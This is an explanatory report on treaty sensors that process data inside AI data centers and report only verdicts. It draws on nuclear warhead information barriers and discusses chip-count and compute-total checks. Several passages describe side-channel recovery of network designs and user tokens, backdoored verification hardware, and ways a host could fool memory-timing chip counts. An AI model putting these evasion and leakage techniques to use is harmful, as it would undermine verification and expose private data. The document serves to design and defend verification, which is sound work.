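# Treaty sensors in AI data centers that process data on site and report only a verdict

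## Why a treaty sensor would report only a verdict

A verdict-only sensor processes its measurements on site and sends out only a short result, in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand. The result might be a chip count, an estimate of how much computing took place, or a flag that reads "compliant" or "not compliant". Such a sensor could help check compliance with a future treaty limiting AI development. Data centers under such a treaty hold commercial and state secrets, so their owners would be unlikely to let a rival government take away detailed recordings of what the machines do.

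The host is the state, including its companies, whose facility the sensor monitors. The inspector is the party that checks compliance. Papers on AI verification usually call them the prover and the verifier. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both host and inspector.

### What the treaty would limit

Most current AI systems are neural networks. Each contains a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the network computes an output from example data. The backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer update changes the weights accordingly. Inference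 runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and needs only the forward pass.

Both activities consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and AI chips are processors that do a great deal of this in parallel. The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single multiplication or addition. A treaty could set its limit as a total (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second), a distinction that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, draw in their comparison of proposed agreements. A simple product connects the two:

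total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of use

To take round numbers, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

The most common example is a ceiling on that total, under which no training run may use more than an agreed number of FLOP. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it as a test case because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the resulting model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Training size is a rough proxy for risk, because a model trained just under the ceiling could still be dangerous, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

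A training ceiling also does not restrict inference. The 10,000 chips in the example could spend all 100 days serving customers without breaking the rule. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and how long they ran can therefore calculate the largest possible violation, but has no evidence that one took place.

### What each side needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, starts with the host declaring its large computing clusters and what it used them for. The inspector then has to establish that the host described the declared work accurately, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden clusters. A sensor in a known building helps mainly with the third task, checking for undeclared work on the declared clusters.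 Scher and Thiergart call the underlying method "compute accounting". The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks the register, and the host then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. With an independent measurement of total use, the inspector can compare the register with what the chips actually did in total.

The host has its own secrets to protect: model weights, the code and algorithms behind them, training data, and whatever customers type into the system. Weights hold the most value in one place. Producing them is a billion-dollar undertaking at the frontier, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training. The location of a data center is much less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.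 What the chips compute is more sensitive, especially if military and intelligence agencies use the same machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that they will, and regard the resulting tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

Two simpler alternatives to a sensor, site visits and chip telemetry, would not reliably show an inspector what the chips computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but also as labor-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring. An inspector who visits every few months can count the chips without learning what they computed between visits. Telemetry consists of the power, temperature and utilization readings that a chip reports about itself. Software under the host's control reads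 those counters, so, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, a dishonest operator could invent the values or replay an old recording of permitted work during a forbidden run.

### What a raw recording gives away

That leaves an independent instrument, such as a probe around a power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp tried this on a single Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, and could usually tell training from inference. If the inspector owned the probe and received its recordings, forgery would be less of a concern, but the host would risk revealing more about its model, because the signal that separates training from inference also carries information about the model.

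Researchers have repeatedly recovered details of a neural network's design from the signals given off by the hardware running it. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor near a chip's power cable and recovered the number, types and sizes of the network's layers. The signal depended on the kind of operation under way and hardly at all on the particular numbers, so it revealed the network's design but not its weights. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) did something similar on five high-end consumer chips from up to six meters away, and through walls, estimating the settings of individual layers with 94.0% accuracy.

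Customer text may be exposed too. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of the model's specialized subnetworks. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used records of which subnetworks handled each token to recover 91.2% of the tokens in a set of passages. The passages were only 32 tokens long. The experiment also started with the routing records, so it did not show that anyone could obtain them from a power reading. But routing decisions often pass between machines in a data center, so a device that copies network traffic could capture them.

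The evidence on weights is much more reassuring for the host. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free readings, far better than any real instrument would give. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to extract the key of AES, a standard encryption method, but could need more than 150,000 to recover even a simple neural network exactly. For a 21-layer image classifier, tiny by current standards, 200,000 recordings were not enough to produce a copy that merely matched its accuracy. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone required more than ten million. They conclude that full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions "remains an open challenge".

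So a host that refuses to release raw data can claim that the data would probably leak the design of its models and might leak some user text, but not that it would leak the weights. A treaty sensor would also record beside the same machines for years, and the inspector could keep the recordings and analyze them again with better methods. Thinning the data before it leaves the site is a possible compromise. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector lost little when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, but that does not establish that the thinned recording is safe to hand over.

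### One short answer, two kinds of trust

The verdict-only sensor avoids this problem by keeping the recording inside the building. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million readings a second, so a five-second recording holds 50 million readings, while a yes-or-no verdict is a single bit. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, comes to 320 billion bits, which would take almost 900 million years to leak at one bit a day. Baker and colleagues make the same point about confidential tests of AI models: if the output is only "pass" or "fail", little information can be stolen through it. The idea comes directly from the information barrier, which nuclear arms inspectors used to solve a version of this problem with warheads. An information barrier is a combination of equipment and procedures that takes in sensitive measurements and releases only an agreed non-sensitive result.

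Even at one bit a day, a device could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under nine months if someone had built it to encode the key in its verdicts. Besides limiting the length of the output, the host therefore needs reason to believe that the output contains only the verdict and that the device has no other way to communicate. Certification is the process by which the host satisfies itself on these points, while authentication is the process by which the inspector satisfies itself that the device reports the truth.

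These two demands conflict whoever builds the sensor. If the inspector builds it, the inspector knows that it reports truthfully, but the host now has a rival's electronics beside its most valuable machines, and Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. If the host builds it, the host need not fear for its secrets, but the inspector receives "compliant" messages from a device that may be incapable of sending anything else. A supplier in a third country does not solve the problem, since each side may suspect that the other has compromised the supplier.

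Reporting only a verdict makes a sensor harder to authenticate than an ordinary instrument. An inspector could check raw data for gaps, repetitions and implausible values, but one who receives a single bit must trust the device itself. The device is also more complicated than a plain power meter, because issuing verdicts requires a processor, code, and perhaps a classifier (a program, usually fitted to examples, that assigns a measurement to a category such as training or inference). Each of these can hide a backdoor, meaning behavior that its maker can trigger later.

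Baker and colleagues suggest remedies. Both sides could use the same design, kept as simple as possible and open to inspection. The host could scan the devices, take a random sample of them apart, and physically restrict what they transmit. The inspector could rely on suppliers it trusts and on enclosures that show signs of tampering. Baker and colleagues call these measures challenging, and they expect full scanning and design disclosure to be harder for chips that analyze data on site, as these sensors do, than for chips that only collect it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead tries, as its title indicates, to do without the shared device.

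### The sensor among six layers of verification

Every serious proposal uses more than one instrument. Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers and argue that each, if fully built, could provide evidence of compliance largely independent of the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers and security flaws; owners might have to replace insecure chips |
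| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power draw and similar quantities, as a check on total compute use | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
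| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by human, cyber and signals methods | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

A verdict-only sensor is a network tap or an analog sensor with the analysis built in. Its main advantage over the on-chip layer is that nobody has to trust or replace the AI chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion in hardware, and they report that the security features already on chips have a mixed record. The sensor's main limitation is that it works only where someone has installed it, so even a perfect sensor in every declared data center would reveal nothing about an undeclared one.

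Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them include some kind of off-chip verification device, while seven call for on-site inspectors.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No AI agreement announced so far appears to require a sensor inside a data center. The closest diplomatic step came during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The announcement did not mention monitoring. Two months later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

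Researchers on both sides are somewhat further along than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computation, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. That estimate depends on both engineering and politics, and the politics are harder to forecast. One of their schemes would require purpose-built verification hardware in data centers, as well as a separate data center that both sides had checked.

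Some hardware does exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps on a rack of H200 chips with recomputation (rerunning work to see whether the results match). It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms on racks of Nvidia H100 servers and publishes its findings, including failures. These projects have moved beyond single-chip laboratory tests. As Amodo describes them, however, neither yet involves a rival state that must certify the equipment before allowing it into a data center.

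## What nuclear arms control learned from information barriers

To prepare for treaties that would limit nuclear warheads directly, weapons laboratories in the United States and Russia have spent decades developing instruments that two rival states could both trust to inspect a secret object. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that earlier agreements limited deployed strategic weapons, so inspectors could count the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. A limit on every warhead, including those in storage, would require inspectors to determine whether a sealed container held a real warhead.

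### What a warhead's radiation reveals

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, and each isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic mass) emits them at its own set of energies. A detector outside the container can count the rays at each energy, and the resulting spectrum shows which isotopes are inside. The spectrum also gives some information about the amount of material and its arrangement, because every layer absorbs and scatters some of the rays. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) warns that an inspector could use such measurements to reverse-engineer the weapon. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) points out that both sides must obey the Nonproliferation Treaty's rules against spreading nuclear weapons, so the inspector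 also has reason to avoid learning the design.

The laboratories developed two kinds of check that could run behind an information barrier. An attribute check tests whether an item meets thresholds that the two sides have negotiated. Two common thresholds are more than 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material. A template check compares the item's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, so they don't have to agree on what the individual numbers mean.

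According to Kütt and Glaser, template checks can use simple, low-resolution detectors and take a few minutes, while attribute checks can take several hours. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty covering many warheads of one type and are generally harder to cheat. Attribute checks suit a mixed collection. But a template is itself secret, and someone has to store it unaltered between inspections.

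### One measurement, from detector to verdict

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001 to carry out template checks. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a design in which the host supplies the equipment, because protecting classified information takes priority. The inspector therefore needs ways to check that equipment.

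The detector is a two-inch-wide sodium iodide crystal that flashes when a gamma ray strikes it. More energetic rays produce brighter flashes, and an electronic analyzer sorts the flashes by energy. The operator first puts a tungsten shield in front of the detector and records the background radiation. Welding rods containing thorium produce two peaks at known energies, which the program uses to set its energy scale. A working detector always registers those peaks, so their absence would reveal a fault.

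Next, the operator removes the shield and measures the warhead for a fixed time. The program subtracts the background and merges the full spectrum into 16 broad energy bins. (Seager and colleagues counted 17, but the list in Seager (2007), *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, has 16, probably because one of them joins two separate ranges.) The program compares only 14 of the bins to identify the warhead. It leaves out one bin that small calibration errors would distort and another whose contents vary from one plutonium item to the next.

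The program then calculates how far those numbers depart from the template:

reduced χ² = average over the bins of (measured count − template count)² ÷ expected variance

The expected variance covers random counting noise and differences among genuine warheads of the same type. In Seager's list, the allowed variation is 1% in the bin around a main gamma-ray line of uranium-235, but 20% in the bin for americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. TRIS confirms the warhead if the result is below 4, which means the typical mismatch is less than about twice its expected size.

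All of this happens on the "red side", the computer that handles classified data. The "black side" is a second computer of the same design that runs the keypad and display. A steel plate about a centimeter thick separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. During a measurement, only whole-number codes may cross. The black side matches each code to a message stored in advance and shows it on TRIS's four-line text screen, whereas several other systems use red and green lights. The designers aimed to prevent any single fault from releasing classified data.

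The inspector can scan the steel case for signs of drilling, which takes about ten minutes, and can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the code with one from a trusted copy. To protect the template, the host and the inspector each contribute a random number, and the red side combines the two numbers into a signing key that neither party knows. At later inspections, the signature shows whether anyone has altered the template.

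Yan and Glaser report that TRIS could reliably identify various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. It needed only a handful of numbers to tell warheads apart. But the first version had weaknesses that could make a foreign inspector doubt its answer. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) noted in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* that the analyzer sat outside the sealed case and that one programmable chip held data that the software check did not cover.

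### Other systems and what they demonstrated

TRIS was one of a series of devices. Five others show how far the work got.

| System | Who built it | What they demonstrated | What stayed unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory (US), from 1988 | Checks on warheads and components in exercises during the 1990s | Proof that the electronics had no hidden switches |
| TRADS | Sandia (US), 1999 | Ten-minute attribute checks on complete weapons | Readings far below the true plutonium mass |
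| AVNG | Russia, with American funding and a joint design | Correct results on plutonium samples before American observers, 2009 | The observers had to follow the tests by video |
| UK-Norway | Both countries, from 2007 | Joint design by a nuclear and a non-nuclear state | Exercises used a stand-in for weapons material |
| 3G-AMS | US laboratories, around 2012 | A plan covering plutonium, uranium and explosives | Nobody built a prototype |

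The Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) shows how hard it can be to choose a meaningful threshold. Its software had to estimate the mass of plutonium without knowing what lay between the plutonium and the detector, because that information is classified. Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, therefore calculated the smallest mass that could have produced the spectrum. The true mass might be higher but should not be lower, so a host could not pass the test with too little plutonium.

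The method worked well on a thin plate containing 375 grams of plutonium-239, giving an estimate of about 330 grams. For a solid ball containing 2,230 grams, it gave only 290. Plutonium absorbs its own radiation, so the detector registers little from the ball's interior. Göttsche and Kirchner calculate that 2.4 millimeters of the metal stops half of the gamma rays at the relevant energy. Any threshold low enough for the ball to pass would also let the plate pass, though the plate holds about a sixth as much plutonium. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that attribute checks lose their relevance when thresholds are so far below the true values that other objects can meet them.

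A neutron counter estimates mass better, but it has to enclose the object, so it can't be part of a portable device for complete weapons. American laboratories included one in a larger system that they showed to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. The system checked six attributes of an actual American weapon component in about an hour, according to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012). The American side certified the system for use at the facility and documented it as though Russia were going to authenticate it.

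AVNG came closest to a test between rivals. It grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency that ran from 1996 to 2002. The Russian institute VNIIEF built the device in the closed city of Sarov. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day trial there in June 2009. The device tested for the presence of plutonium, for a mass above 2 kg and for a weapons-grade isotope ratio, and showed each result as a red or green light. A 3.5 kg sample of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights. The other samples, including a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, also produced the correct pattern. When the testers opened a door or cut the power, the system shut down as designed.

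The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area and watched recordings each afternoon. To show that the recordings were genuine, the Russian operators displayed objects the Americans had given them that morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and waved at the camera when asked by telephone.

AVNG's two modes did more to help the observers. The open mode displayed the full measurement of an unclassified sample, and the secure mode showed only the lights. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains why good results in the open mode were also evidence about the secure one. The computer that made the measurement received no signal telling it which mode was in use. It could send data to the control computer but could not receive any, so it could not measure correctly in the open mode and falsely in the secure one. Even so, the paper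 describes authentication as an accumulation of many partial safeguards that will generally not produce absolute confidence.

Norway has no nuclear weapons and the United Kingdom could not share information about its own, so the two countries used cobalt-60 in place of weapons material. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* justified the substitution as a way to discuss every technical problem freely. In 2009 each country built a prototype to a common design. According to Hoibraten (2011), the device gave a green light if "fissile material" was present. A later version could estimate the ratio of plutonium isotopes. The partners published the code and circuit diagrams, which makes their device one of the most open in the series.

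The Third Generation Attribute Measurement System, or 3G-AMS, was meant to combine these earlier efforts. Archer's *Third Generation Attribute Measurement System* lists twelve possible attributes, including the mass and thickness of explosives. The plan also gave the people responsible for authentication a semi-independent role from the start of the design, because authentication "has not been truly exercised in the past". This assessment came from inside the American program after more than twenty years of work. Hosts had repeatedly satisfied themselves that a device would protect their secrets, but inspectors had not had a comparable chance to confirm that its results were true.

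### Thirty years without an accepted system

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after almost thirty years of research, "no viable and widely accepted system has emerged". Their test is demanding but fair. The host must be willing to let the device measure classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which may require access to the equipment afterwards. They found that no system had met both conditions at once and blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. They were presenting their own alternative, built around a 1970s processor, so they had some reason to stress the failures of modern hardware. But Archer's remark supports their conclusion, and *List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Padilla, Komkov and colleagues, 2023) also stated that a complete, end-to-end technical solution had never existed.

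Distrust of electronics is only part of the explanation. The laboratories also had little opportunity to finish a device for real use, because no treaty called for one. American and Russian experts turned to attribute checks partly to verify plutonium bound for a Russian storage site at Mayak. Russia then decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted into unclassified forms, and Yan and Glaser report that the planned measurements did not go ahead. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, attributes part of AVNG's long delay to budgets and policymakers, and says staff turnover slowed the work further. Mutual trust in a device has proved hard to achieve, but this history does not show that determined governments would fail to achieve it.

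The hardware has improved since 2019. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of TRIS that puts the red and black sides in separate sealed cases and arranges the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily. These changes should help both certification and authentication, but there has still been no test in which one state exposes a secret object to the device and a rival accepts the result.

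### Where to discard the data

Every information barrier discards data at some point between the detector and the display. Padilla and colleagues describe the choice of that point as a conflict between the two parties. Discarding data near the detector protects the host, because fewer components handle secrets and nobody can recover the discarded data. The inspector prefers a later point, because a full spectrum permits a more rigorous analysis. TRIS compromises by recording a full spectrum on the red side and then reducing it to bins.

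Padilla and colleagues moved the reduction almost to the detector itself. Their program assigns each possible gamma-ray energy a weight for each of a few categories. When a ray arrives, the program adds its weights to the running scores and forgets the ray:

score for a category = starting value + weight of ray 1 + weight of ray 2 + ...

After an agreed number of rays, the highest score decides the category. The device keeps four numbers and never assembles a spectrum. This works because the calculation is linear, so adding each ray's contribution one at a time gives the same answer as analyzing all the rays together. A typical neural network is not linear and would need the complete spectrum first.

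In simulations, the method distinguished weapons material from medical, industrial and other nuclear sources with 83% accuracy. An error rate of about one in six is too high for a treaty, although the researchers deliberately used very diverse test sources and called the work a proof of concept. An inspector who doubted a result would also have nothing to re-examine.

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise that lets the host give up secrecy in stages. Punched cards would hold the secret template, and a public mask laid over a card would reveal the counts in selected energy bins while hiding the rest. TRIS cannot reveal only part of its template, because it signs the template as a single block.

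### Proving that the reference item is genuine

A template check is reliable only if the template came from a real warhead. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, every matching fake will pass, and the host can keep all its real warheads hidden. The digital signature in TRIS cannot detect this, because it proves only that nobody has changed the template since the device recorded it. Padilla and colleagues call this dependence a single point of failure and say that researchers often leave the problem to future work.

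The usual suggestion is to pick a warhead at random from a missile in service, on the theory that a state would not deploy fakes. Padilla and colleagues object that this could work only for land-based missiles that the inspector can watch continuously. Bombs, cruise missiles and submarine warheads are easier to move. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the host had up to six hours between the notice and the inspection, which they consider ample time for a swap. Some proposals would measure only the plutonium core, but the host would have to remove it in private and would then have another opportunity to tamper.

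Attribute checks offer a partial solution because they don't need a reference. An inspector could first test the reference warhead for plutonium of the right mass and composition, then use its template to check the other warheads. This would catch crude fakes, but not a host who put real weapons-grade plutonium into something other than a warhead, unless the attributes also covered geometry or explosives.

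### Methods that never record the secret

Some physicists have tried to avoid the need for trusted electronics by designing the measurement so that it produces no secret data. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Yan and Glaser describe a method from Princeton University that sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead and into a bank of simple, non-electronic detectors. The detectors would normally record an image of the interior, but before the inspection the host loads them with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, the beam adds the positive, the two cancel, and the inspector sees a blank result. A pattern appears if the host has removed or replaced material. A host that loads a false negative to match a fake warhead risks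 exposure if it must prepare several sets of detectors and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the reference warhead.

Sandia's version of the idea needs no preloading. According to Sandia Lab News, it uses a rotating cylinder whose mask has a pattern on one half and the inverse pattern on the other. Identical objects on opposite sides produce an image and an anti-image, which add up to a constant signal.

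Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pursued another approach, which uses an isotopic filter. A beam passes through the warhead and then through a foil whose composition only the host knows. Different isotopes absorb different energies, and the detector registers only the combined absorption of warhead and foil. The inspector can check whether the reference warhead and the tested warhead give the same result with the same foil, but cannot work out how much of the absorption came from the warhead and how much from the foil.

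These methods reduce the need to trust a processor, but they are all template methods, so they still have the problem of the reference warhead. Those that use a beam also need a neutron or X-ray source, and Padilla and colleagues note that each side would have to check that equipment too.

### What carries over to data centers

AVNG's open and secure modes would work well in AI data centers. An inspector could ask a data center to train a public model while the sensor displayed its full readings, and then switch the sensor to verdicts only. As in AVNG, the measuring part should receive no signal about which mode is in use. Such tests would be much easier for AI than for warheads, because anyone can download and run an open model, while the British and Norwegian teams had to use cobalt and the Russians had to manufacture special plutonium samples. The restricted link inside TRIS would also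 suit a sensor that should send only a few agreed messages.

Luke also argues that developers can design an information barrier only for a specific agreement and set of secrets, and that general research on the subject wastes resources. AI researchers are now designing sensors before any treaty has settled what they should report, so some of those sensors may turn out to report the wrong things. But Luke's advice is harder to apply to AI. AVNG took about a decade even after its designers had agreed on three attributes, and governments that waited for a signed AI treaty before starting work could face a similar delay while the technology changed.

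The difference in operating time is a serious problem. A warhead inspection lasts from minutes to hours, and afterwards the host can switch off the device and erase its memory. A data center sensor would have to work for years, mostly unattended. White reports an estimate that one American attribute system had an 82.5% chance of lasting ten years without a replacement part. At that rate, more than one sensor in six would need a repair within ten years, and each repair would give both sides a reason to check the device again. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be tolerable for a few dozen warheads, but a sensor that issued a verdict every hour would raise about 88 false alarms a year.

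Templates transfer poorly to AI data centers. Warheads of one type are nearly identical and change slowly, mostly through predictable radioactive decay. Training runs differ in model, software, chip and scale, so a recording of one would soon be out of date as a reference for others. The zero-knowledge methods cannot be copied directly either, because they need two objects that should match.

Attribute checks look more promising, since a limit on total computation is already a threshold. But the power draw and network traffic of a training run depend on software that the host writes and can rewrite after learning what the sensor measures. Plutonium, by contrast, emits gamma rays at energies that no government can change, so Mitchell and Tolk could say that other radioactive sources would not fool TRADS. A host can hide plutonium behind lead but cannot give it the spectrum of another element.

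## Choosing among chip counts, compute totals and compliance flags

What an AI treaty sensor should report depends on the rule it checks. A cap on the number of AI chips calls for a count, and a ceiling on computation calls for an estimate of FLOP. A ban on some activity, such as training in a building reserved for inference, calls for a yes or no.

| Verdict | Rule it suits | What the sensor measures | What one report reveals | How it can be wrong |
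|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | A cap on chips, or a ban on moving them | Images, chip signatures or the speed of memory | About 17 bits, for an exact count up to 100,000 | Another machine answers for a missing chip |
| Compute total | A ceiling on FLOP over some period | Mainly energy use | Under 7 bits, if the total has 100 possible levels | Energy per operation varies |
| Compliance flag | A ban on an activity, or any fixed limit | Whatever the rule restricts | One bit | False alarms and missed violations |

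### Counting chips

A host can cheat on a chip count by bringing undeclared chips into a monitored building, or by moving declared chips to a secret site while the inspector still counts them. Scher and Thiergart worry mainly about chips that leave. In their low-tech scheme, inspectors visit each data center, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none are taken away. A verdict-only version could keep the video on site and report only whether equipment has left. This needs no new technology, but a camera can't show whether a server contains working chips or dummies.

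Electricity use provides a rough cross-check on the chip count. The research group Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the other components in and around the servers, then by a factor for cooling and other building overhead, which averaged 1.14 at specialized AI data centers in 2023. A chip that draws 700 watts therefore adds about 1,450 watts to the facility's load, and 100,000 such chips at full power need about 145 megawatts. An error of 5% in either factor shifts the count by about 5,000 chips, so the check could expose only a large discrepancy.

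Chips could also identify themselves. In Scher and Thiergart's high-tech scheme, each chip holds a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages in a way no device without the key can imitate. A sensor could send every chip a fresh random message and count the valid signatures. The time a reply takes to reach servers in known places also limits how far the chip can be from those servers. The scheme would require new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one. It would fail if someone extracted a key, because another machine could then sign for a chip that had been removed.

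In a memory challenge, which needs no key, the inspector fills a chip's memory with incompressible random numbers and later asks, without warning, for a calculation that uses them. A chip that no longer holds the numbers has to fetch them from elsewhere, so its answer arrives late.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this on an Nvidia H100 with 60 GB of random data. When the data sat in the server's main memory instead of the chip's own, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, and the two sets of response times did not overlap. They then ran language models on the same chip. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, pushed some of the random data out of the chip's memory, which was detectable because the answer came late. The test used almost no power between challenges, but it occupied most of the memory that the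 chip would otherwise use for work. They did not set a formal threshold or calculate how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss a violation.

An inspector could turn the test into a count by giving every chip different random numbers and testing all the chips at once. A host that declares 1,000 chips with 60 GB of data each would need 60 terabytes of fast memory to answer on time. If it had moved 200 of the chips away, it would be 12 terabytes short unless it had found a substitute. Testing the chips one at a time would not work, because the host could move the data between them. A pass would show that at least 1,000 chips' worth of memory is present, so the test can catch missing chips but not extra ones.

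A host could remove some chips and store their data in spare memory on another server, and this substitution is difficult to detect. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how timing might expose it. Reading a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching the same data from another server requires a network round trip of about 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. Random delays in the network card range from tens of nanoseconds to the low hundreds, so the difference should be visible on a carefully tuned connection if the probe sits right beside the server.

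As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated a test that can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network. The 350-millisecond gap on the H100 built up over many reads of a very large block of data and separated two kinds of memory inside one machine, so it isn't evidence that such a test would work. If a cheating host fetched a few values from a neighboring server, that would add only a microsecond or two of delay.

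Monfared and colleagues also describe a fingerprint based on small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic. It can show that an answer came from an H100 rather than another chip model, but it cannot distinguish one H100 from another. A host with identical chips at a second site could still use them to answer.

Inspectors could use the same technique to show that a machine holds nothing else. If random numbers fill all of its memory, there is no room for the weights of an undeclared model. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on Amodo's blog, works out how long this would take. The machine generates the numbers itself from a short seed, which avoids sending hundreds of terabytes over the network, but a cheat could then discard some numbers and recompute them when asked. The design therefore requires at least 65,536 steps to recompute any missing number, more than the roughly 40,900 the test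 processor could calculate in the one millisecond allowed for a reply.

samdorey estimated from measurements on H200 hardware that filling the working memory of one tray of a newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Filling the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. Less than 1 GB should remain unwiped, mostly for drivers and the operating system. The one-millisecond limit stops a host from recomputing the numbers, but it leaves time for hundreds of fetches from another server. Until someone demonstrates finer timing, the inspector would have to disconnect the machine from its neighbors during the test.

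An exact count reveals the host's capacity, and a series of counts also reveals its purchases and breakdowns. Individual signatures would let the inspector follow particular chips, which the treaty doesn't need, so the sensor should add the signatures up on site and release only the sum.

### Estimating a compute total

A ceiling on computation requires an estimate of how hard the chips worked. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is close to the published peak of an H100, which Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give as 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Real programs spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the chips achieve 40% of the peak:

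100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

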